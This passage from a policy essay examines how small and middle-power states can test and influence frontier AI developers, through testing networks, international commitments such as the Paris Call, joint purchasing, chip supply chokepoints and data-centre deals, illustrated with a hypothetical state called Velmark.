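Seah and colleagues say they were mainly interested in methods of testing, not in the models' scores, and they call the two agents only Model A and Model B. The exercise would be of little use to a health minister choosing between products, but it would teach testers a good deal, for example about how much of a program to translate along with the task. The report on the cybersecurity strand separately analyses variations in the prompts and bugs in the virtual machines. Both can make two laboratories disagree about the same model, and institutes need to eliminate such differences before relying on each other's results.

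The network finished its first guide to best practice in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. According to AISI, it covers the choice of benchmarks, comparable settings, elicitation and record-keeping. A companion paper by the French institute, on working with limited resources, has good advice for Velmark's 15 staff. It recommends starting with the decision that a test will inform and asking which results would change it. A quick, cheap test can then show whether a longer one is worthwhile.

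### Company reports, UN science and a treaty

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima process. Since 2025 the OECD has invited companies to complete a questionnaire about how they follow the code, covering risk assessment, security and incidents, and has published the answers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to respond.

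Any government, including those outside the G7, can read these answers side by side. But companies respond voluntarily and decide how much detail to give, and the OECD doesn't verify what they write. The answers are most useful for finding further questions to ask. If one developer describes how it monitors internal agents and another leaves the subject out, Velmark can ask the second one why.

The United Nations has two bodies with nearly universal reach and no power over developers. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts (Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026)). In June 2026 it warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", on its own or through malicious users (UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026)). The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva that July. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Security Council that the panel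 gives all countries the same evidence and the Dialogue gives each of them a voice (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The panel can't compel companies to show it anything, so it knows only what developers and testers choose to share about unreleased models.

The only treaty among these arrangements comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Its 2024 convention on AI requires states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI, and to assess and manage the risks. Each state may apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or take other measures of its own. National security and most research and development are exempt. States report on their compliance to a conference of the parties, which cannot impose fines.

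Ten parties signed the convention on its opening day in September 2024, including the United States, the UK and the EU, and Canada and Japan signed five months later. But signing doesn't bind a state until it ratifies, and the convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. Even if every signatory ratified it, the convention would do little for a state worried about frontier models, because it binds governments and lets each decide how strictly to treat its own developers.

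### The commitments of November 2026

| Initiative | Who has agreed | To what | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies at first; more since | Common evaluation methods, incident alerts, shutdown mechanisms | National authorities and outside evaluators |
| UN risk management framework | Nobody yet | Shared safety measures, testing and transparency | Independent oversight, by a body still to be chosen |
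| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Human control, disclosure, outside checks, beneficial use | Independent experts, still to be chosen |

France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. So did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). By 23 November, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories.

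The central promise of the Paris Call, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is that developers will support testing by independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A company that already turns testers away could argue that it was complying. The declaration sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said that it lacks teeth.

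The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. Few countries have such standards for frontier models, so for now the promise adds little outside the EU. It would matter more if countries made acceptance of the principles a condition for market access, as Macron wants.

Other parts of the Call are more useful to a non-leading state. Developers promise to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, where outsiders currently see least. All signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in a public repository. An outsider can easily check this promise, because the signatories will have broken it if the repository is still empty in a year.

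An earlier appeal by Finland and Norway went further, calling for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. It had the support of 21 countries and the European Commission when the Dutch government published it in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). By late November, 32 states had signed. The appeal does not bind developers, but it shows that a fair number of governments would support compulsory testing.

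At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had explained that countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation. States are more likely to agree to such a framework than to a treaty or regulation, but it is also less likely to change their behaviour. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold them to the deadline.

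The British government wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The G20 includes both leading states but works by consensus, so either could weaken or block the text. Under the proposal, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how developers manage those risks. The Prime Minister's Office says AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and will make its expertise available to other countries.

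### How small states could divide the work

Small states can share the work of oversight without waiting for any of these agreements. Suppose Velmark and four neighbours each have an oversight body of 15 people, ten of them testers, and all five want the same five tests, covering attacks on hospitals, attacks on power grids, payment fraud, election manipulation and help with biological weapons. If each test takes four testers to build and maintain, a country working alone would need 20 testers, twice as many as it has.

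Together, the five countries have 50 testers. Each country builds one test with four people and assigns a fifth to repeat a neighbour's test independently. That uses 25 testers and leaves every country five for its own priorities. The countries could also share the round-the-clock watch over long runs, which would take about one tester from each. They could divide up developers' risk reports, with one analyst reading each report for all five countries.

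Ministers like to announce their own tests, so two countries may build the same one without knowing it. A shared register of planned tests would prevent most of this duplication. Some repetition is useful, though. If each laboratory has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake, and the mistakes are independent, repeating a test in a second laboratory cuts the chance that every result is wrong from 10% to 1%. Third and fourth runs add much less. The mistakes won't be fully independent if both laboratories use the same software, so the second should at least write its own scoring code.

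Dependence on one large institute is a more serious weakness. Many countries rely on AISI's software and advice, and Britain's new offer of help will probably add to them. If AISI's tasks had a flaw, everyone who copied them would inherit it. When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to keep new models from AISI, any state that depended on the British results had to wait too. Small states could reduce this risk by negotiating access separately, preferably with developers in more than one country.

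One careless member can also lose access for the whole group. If each of ten institutes has a 2% chance of leaking a developer's secrets in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. A developer might reasonably refuse to take that risk. If only three institutes handle the model and the other seven receive the findings, the chance falls to about 6%. The seven then have to trust the three, which will be easier if the institutes take turns testing.

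### States missing from the negotiations

Most African and many Asian states are not represented in the groups that do this work. Kenya is the network's only African member, and its Asian members are Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The G7 has no African member and only one from Asia. None of the eleven states from outside the Council of Europe that helped negotiate its convention was African. Guterres told an AI summit in New Delhi that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries", according to United Nations in India (2026).

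Many more countries attend the UN's talks. Guterres said in Barbados that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. Mia Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, complained there that small states often get no say in the rules that affect them. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), she wants it to be a condition of sale that buyers can cut off a model in an emergency. Frontier developers are unlikely to have thought of this condition themselves, because it protects customers from the developers' own products.

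A small group reaches agreement faster, and ten institutes can compare methods in a way that 190 governments can't. But having so few members also makes the tests worse. A brief by the UN's scientific panel recommends that countries test AI in their own languages, because in many languages models perform far worse and can be less safe. Most speakers of those languages live in countries outside the network. Kenya's ten fraud tasks show that a newcomer can contribute something valuable without a large budget, and the network could invite other countries to contribute tasks before offering them full membership.

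Sebastian Bastian, a minister in the Bahamas, has asked for small island states to be included from the outset, and warned that access to the technology means little without the capacity to use and sustain it (The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026)). Attending oversight meetings is likewise of little use without the capacity to test, because a country with no testers has to take other countries' results on trust.

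### Whether states can coordinate without a treaty

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that states can't coordinate as long as private companies hold the data on what AI models can do. States can't easily agree on a limit if none of them can tell who has passed it. Governments that negotiate over missiles at least know how many they have. In AI, even the US government depends on companies for much of what it knows, and foreign governments usually know less.

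Others reply that practice is converging without a treaty. Finlay (2026) argues in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists. Some evidence supports this view. Most leading Western developers now publish safety frameworks, the EU and California both require them, and nine members of the network ran the same test in nine languages. But even the EU and California laws still use categories of incident that don't match.

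In banking, central banks and supervisors agree on rules, such as how much capital banks must hold, through the Basel Committee. The committee has no legal authority, yet many countries have put its standards into law, which supports the view that a treaty isn't essential. But bank supervisors can already order their own banks to let them inspect their records, and most AI institutes have no such power over developers. Chatham House is therefore right about evidence on closed and unreleased models, but its critics are right about methods, because institutes can develop these on open-weight models without anyone's permission.

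States could also share some of the evidence without a treaty. The EU's AI Office already receives the full safety frameworks and Model Reports of developers that signed the Code of Practice. A developer could allow the Office to pass copies to institutes elsewhere that accept the same confidentiality rules. Velmark and its neighbours could ask every signatory for this permission on the same day and publish a list of those that agreed.

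## Turning findings into influence

A developer that refuses Velmark's request can ignore the published list without losing anything. Developers can ignore most findings in the same way. Suppose Velmark's testers show that a new model can get from one infected hospital laptop to the patient records. The health ministry can order its hospitals to repair their networks, but it can't order the developer to strengthen the model's safeguards. To get the developer to respond, the ministry needs to be able to withhold something that the developer or its home government values.

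### Customers

A government can threaten to keep a product off its market. Italy did so in 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. ChatGPT went offline there for about four weeks and returned with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training. These changes were easy to make, and European privacy law already supported the order, so the case is weak evidence that a developer would retrain a model to please one country.

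Suppose an outside test costs a developer €15 million a year in staff time and delay, and the developer makes a yearly profit of €5 million in Velmark. If Velmark alone requires the test, the developer would do better to leave. If Velmark and four neighbours of the same size require a single test and all accept its result, the test still costs €15 million, but the developer would lose €25 million in profit by leaving all five countries. If they require five different tests, the tests would cost €75 million and the developer would have reason to leave all five.

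If a state excludes a developer's service, its own hospitals and businesses lose access to it, and the United States may retaliate. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that once a European rule becomes a real nuisance, a developer can get the US administration to help it avoid complying. Nobody knows how far the administration would go, because the EU has not yet tested it.

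### Public purchasing

Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, or 13.6% of GDP, according to Brookings. Very little of that is for AI. But 1% of the total would be €20 billion a year, twice the public money behind the EU's current tender for large AI data centres.

Brookings proposes that European, Japanese and South Korean governments commit a fixed share of their purchases in fields such as telecommunications, defence and robotics, and open those tenders to each other's suppliers. Companies could then borrow against the promised orders, as Airbus did with the orders that launched its aircraft. By contrast, the European cloud project Gaia-X had a standards association but little capital and no product. Buying across borders has a recent precedent in defence. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* reports that Canada became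 the first non-EU country to join the EU's joint defence purchasing programme.

The Brookings proposal would put only indirect pressure on frontier developers. A government with other suppliers can refuse a contract more credibly, but the proposal focuses on industrial AI, and a Japanese model for factory robots won't replace a frontier model that finds flaws in hospital software. Oversight would benefit more if the same governments wrote the same testing requirements into their contracts. Such requirements are also easier to defend under trade law than a preference for allied suppliers, because they treat every bidder alike.

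Purchasing conditions can leave the buyer with a worse or more expensive product. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht describes French civil servants who spend the first five minutes of meetings trying to log into a domestic alternative to Zoom, then give up and use the phone. Those delays do little harm, but an inferior diagnostic model in a hospital would do much more. No group of states has yet tried binding joint purchasing of AI. The EU's nearest equivalent is a June 2026 bill, not yet adopted, that would add criteria other than price to cloud and AI tenders.

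### Steps in the chip supply chain

Several non-leading states host companies that make something the AI industry can't easily get elsewhere.

| State | What its companies supply | Who would run short first |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns and have no competitor | Chip factories, above all in Taiwan and South Korea |
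| Germany | Zeiss optics and Trumpf lasers for those machines | ASML |
| Japan | Silicon wafers and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing | Chip factories in many countries |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of most advanced chips | American chip designers such as Nvidia |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | American chip designers |

A government could withhold exports until a developer or the US government met a demand. A Dutch halt would be poorly targeted, because the shortage would affect factories in Taiwan and South Korea before it affected any American developer. Machines already installed would keep working. ASML sold 44 of its extreme ultraviolet machines in 2024 for €8.3 billion, so a year's halt at that rate would cost about 0.7% of Dutch GDP. The United States could respond quickly, since the machines contain American parts and US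 export rules apply to some foreign equipment made with American technology.

Japan used a position like this against South Korea in 2019. During a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, it began to require individual export licences for three chipmaking materials, officially for security reasons. In the first five months of that year, South Korea had bought 94% of its fluorinated polyimide, 92% of its photoresists and 44% of its hydrogen fluoride from Japan. South Korea's purchases of Japanese hydrogen fluoride came to only about $67 million in 2018, while its chip exports, which depended on these materials, exceeded $120 billion.

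South Korean factories kept running, partly because Japan went on granting licences. Their owners also looked for other suppliers, and by 2022 purchases of Japanese hydrogen fluoride had fallen 88%, to about $8 million. Photoresists were harder to replace, and Japan still supplied more than three quarters of them. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean government offered to arrange the compensation itself. The controls had lasted almost four years and may not have caused that concession, and Japanese hydrogen fluoride suppliers had lost most of their South Korean business.

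Better evidence that a chokepoint can change American policy comes from China, the other leading state. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, and within weeks the United States suspended one of its own export rules for a year as part of a truce. But no middle power is as large as China, and most of those in the table rely on American military protection.

Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment recommend acquiring such positions, while Brookings warns against using them to apply pressure and Leicht says using them to halt AI development would be "economically suicidal." This advice conflicts less than it seems to. The Netherlands benefits from ASML without threatening anyone, because American officials know that a quarrel with the Dutch could disrupt chip production. Such a position is much better suited to keeping access to AI than to forcing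 a developer to change a model.

States without a chokepoint will need a long time to build one. Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing services from 1% to 8% in ten years, according to the Bennett School (2026). To do so, its share would have to grow by about 23% a year. Even then, customers could still turn to other countries, which would supply the other 92%.

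### Sites and electricity

AI companies need places to build data centres, and a state can offer land, permits and electricity in return for guaranteed access or early testing. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht says developers may want to spread their computing beyond the United States to reduce political risk, including local opposition to data centres. But he thinks they can do so only if a large site takes about 18 to 24 months to build, not four years.

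Britain would struggle to make an attractive offer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industrial electricity costs three times as much in Britain as in the United States, and that 80% of Britain's data-centre capacity is in London. As a rough calculation, a 100-megawatt site running all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost $70 million at an American price of $80 per megawatt-hour and $210 million at three times that price. If the buildings and equipment cost $4 billion and last five years, the more expensive electricity raises the yearly total by 16%, from $870 million to about $1 billion. A company might accept the extra cost in exchange for political safety, but long delays would be harder to accept when its rivals' computing power is growing so quickly.

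Governments have tried such deals, but Leicht notes that most of OpenAI's agreements with countries are limited in scope and that a broader technology deal between Britain and the United States has stalled. Caffarra (2026) objects to the whole approach in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, arguing that Europe would give American companies permits, subsidies and tax breaks and end up more dependent on them. Her objection is strongest where a government grants these benefits first and gets only a promise of access in return. The government could instead tie the site's power contract to continued access and testing, though enforcing such a clause might discourage future investors.

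### Publication

Velmark could also publish its testers' findings at almost no cost and without needing permission. Publication has influenced a frontier developer at least once, when METR's criticism led Anthropic to revise its February risk report. It has less influence on a company whose buyers already expect it to be careless.

The main risk of publishing a finding is that the developer may stop cooperating with a testing body that embarrasses it. A finding published too hastily can also help attackers or turn out to be wrong. Velmark could reduce these risks by giving the developer 30 days to reply, then publishing the finding, without technical details, together with any reply. To ensure a response even if the developer stays silent, Velmark could also pass a law requiring its own ministries to answer each finding in public within a set time, much as the British government is expected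 to reply to parliamentary committees within two months.

Newman (2026) argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era. If that is right, middle powers should aim their pressure at companies. But in June 2026 a single order from Washington made Anthropic switch off its best models worldwide, so a company may not be free to satisfy a foreign government even if it wants to.

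### Carnegie's four futures

How well each kind of pressure works will depend on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his co-authors sort the possibilities by how fast the frontier advances and by what they call the "frontier premium", the gap in ability between top models and inexpensive ones, including open-weight models. They define Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large gap. The table assigns their other three names to the remaining combinations based on what the names suggest, and its last two columns are a judgement about the kinds of pressure described above.

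| Future | Progress | Gap | What holds up | What weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Chip supplies, data-centre sites | Customers and contracts, since the best models may not be for sale; publication, since outsiders can't test them |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Chip supplies, sites, very large markets | Purchasing by small states, which have no good substitute |
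| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Purchasing, publication | New laws, which arrive too late |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Customers, purchasing, publication | Chip supplies, since there is less to bargain for |

A buyer's threat to go elsewhere weakens as the gap grows, but a supplier's threat to cut off supply doesn't. This helps explain why Winter-Levy and his co-authors consider chokepoints valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. Fast progress can even give a chip supplier more leverage. If the world's computing power doubles every nine months, a developer that has kept pace but then gets no new chips for nine months ends up with half the computing power it would otherwise have had.

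In Chokepoint World, developers learn to prevent distillation and protect their methods, and the American lead over China grows quickly. US security agencies then restrict the best models, whose cyber and military abilities far exceed those of Mythos. This hasn't happened yet. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model is about three months behind, which fits Transform or Die, though the gap in hacking ability is about twice as long.

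### Britain in each future

Britain has a large public health service, a major financial centre and a respected testing institute, but no company with a role in chipmaking comparable to ASML's. Arm, which designs processors in Cambridge, comes closest, but a Japanese group owns most of it and customers already hold licences for many of its designs. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but if the government seized it, many of the staff could leave, and Google would still control most of the chips.

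Adopt for Advantage would suit Britain best. The health service could choose among several adequate models, so a developer that refused testing would risk losing a very large customer. Parliament would have time to give the AI Security Institute a reserve power to demand access. Most of the economic gain would come from using AI well, and Leicht and Ball think this is the race middle powers can win.

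In Transform or Die, the institute could test the best open-weight models without asking anyone, but its findings would go out of date within weeks. Threatening to exclude a developer would be pointless when anyone could download a model nearly as good. Britain would do better to repair hospital and bank software before criminals got the same tools.

Tiered Access would make Britain's position depend on Washington's opinion of it. The institute's skill is a reason to put Britain in the top tier, because American agencies could learn from its tests. But the White House kept new models from the institute for several weeks in the autumn of 2026. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* recommends that the government build enough leverage to secure guaranteed long-term access by the end of this parliament. Such a guarantee would be most realistic under Tiered Access.

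Britain would be weakest in Chokepoint World. It would have expensive electricity and little control over chips, and developers' own government might bar them from the British market. Britain would need help from states such as the Netherlands and Japan, and could offer them testing in return. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) likewise recommends building alliances as well as national strengths. Britain would have to make these arrangements early, because a Dutch government that already had guaranteed access would have little reason to risk it for Britain.

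Faster power connections and a strong testing institute would be useful in all four futures. A large national model would be useful in fewer, because good substitutes would be cheap if the gap were small, and the national model would lag if the gap were large.

### Whether to steer development at all

Leicht thinks non-leading states should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop frontier models. He doubts that the EU could enforce a burdensome rule against American opposition, and says the UN has no real power over an issue when a major power objects. He also argues that market rules work best while officials can settle them quietly, which is how Europe's privacy law took hold, and that AI is now too prominent for this.

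He adds that the attempt does harm, because American opponents can dismiss AI safety as a European import, and governments at home stop listening to advisers who seem willing to sacrifice national interests. He would rather see safety experts help middle powers defend themselves against misuse, protect workers' incomes and avoid conflicts that uneven access to AI could cause.

Events in 2026 partly support Leicht. By early December, the EU had publicly done no more than request information, and an American order in June overrode everyone else's access. But the US government now tests frontier models before release and has asked companies to hire auditors, which makes such measures harder to dismiss as foreign. Leicht also calls the safety chapter of the EU's Code a very effective way of implementing the law. His argument is much stronger against a forced halt to development than against a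 request for an audit report.

The survey by Schwab and colleagues supports a different answer, because many of the gaps it found are in domestic law, such as prohibitions that nobody monitors and risk assessments that no authority receives. A state can close these gaps without agreement abroad or confronting the United States. The government would then learn sooner when a model had caused harm, though the model itself would be no safer. Leicht should have little objection, since most of this work concerns how people in the country use AI.

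### Building a joint frontier model

A group of states could try to end its dependence by building its own frontier model. In his interview with Reed, recorded in June 2026, Leicht estimated that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. By that estimate, it would now cost about $600 billion. European countries, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea could afford this together. For comparison, Brookings expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure.

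The project would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, or roughly 7 million H100-equivalents, more than the 6.1 million the five leading developers together were using at the end of 2025. The United States could refuse to export the chips, cut off the coding agents that engineers now depend on, or retaliate by imposing tariffs and sharing less intelligence. The members would therefore need considerable leverage before they started.

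Leicht calls this the only certain protection against losing access to the frontier, but he thinks it probably won't happen, because no treasury would willingly fund it. He would first try to secure access by making allies useful to the American AI industry. His *Import Imperatives* recommends contracts with several developers, software that lets a buyer change models easily, and some domestic computing for national security. These measures help more with rising prices and rationing than with a complete cut-off. For a cut-off, he suggests keeping a weaker allied model as a fallback.

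A joint model would give its members a developer they could inspect and a stronger bargaining position, but it wouldn't make American models safer, and it would add a competitor at the frontier. Members that had just spent $600 billion might be reluctant to delay their own release for further testing.

### Keeping economic and military weight

A plan in Forethought's newsletter advises middle powers against building frontier models, jointly or individually, because catching up with the United States seems too hard. Its writer expects superintelligence to make the country overwhelmingly rich and powerful, perhaps producing 99% of world output. The writer wants middle powers to stay useful to the United States as long as they can. They would host data centres, buy shares in AI companies, build factories and robots, and support American foreign policy in return for access to frontier models.

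The writer hopes that access alone might be enough. To create value, AI needs factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price, much of the gain could go to whoever has these. That has happened with other general-purpose technologies, but it becomes less likely if one company gets far ahead or robots replace the workers.

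The plan also relies on threats. Middle powers would have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States withheld its models, and might later demand the means to disable American data centres. A threat to side with China is hard to believe when it comes from a country that American troops defend, and an attack on a data centre could start a war. As a last resort, middle powers would insist that superintelligence be built to refuse any order to crush them. The writer admits that this would require the United States to hand permanent power to AI, and that outsiders could hardly verify compliance.

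### Whether middle powers can act together

Most of these plans need several states to cooperate under pressure. Gideon Rachman is sceptical in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), arguing that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t fall for the middle-power mirage* (2026) calls cooperation among middle powers an aspiration that is not yet achievable. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) is more hopeful, describing a growing recognition that middle powers need to cooperate and calling for Britain to lead. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, adds that global limits would still need the United States and China.

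American pressure could divide such a group early. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, includes the EU, Japan and South Korea. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters, that would bar members from also joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters couldn't establish whether officials would send the letter.

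Some kinds of pressure require more unity than others. A customer boycott fails if half the customers keep buying, but ASML's machines have no substitute, so a Dutch refusal to export them would matter even if Japan kept selling photoresists. The Netherlands would then face American retaliation alone. Its partners could promise to share the losses, but keeping that promise would be harder than making it.

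Some of the disagreement is about facts. Leicht expects the United States to defeat outside regulation, while supporters of the EU's law expect companies to comply. Brookings thinks allied suppliers can be competitive in critical industries, while Leicht fears that governments will protect weak national champions. Much also depends on how large the frontier premium becomes, which nobody knows.

The rest of the disagreement is about aims. Brookings wants to preserve industrial choice, Forethought's writer wants to prevent domination by a superpower, and the safety advocates whom Leicht criticises want to reduce the chance of a worldwide catastrophe, even at some disadvantage to their own country. A government could accept all of Leicht's predictions and still press for testing abroad, because a catastrophe that began in California could also kill its citizens.

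The EU could settle part of the factual dispute by fining an American frontier developer. If the company paid and changed its practices, Leicht's prediction would look too pessimistic. If Washington threatened tariffs and the Commission withdrew the fine, smaller states would have good reason to limit their demands to what they can enforce at home.
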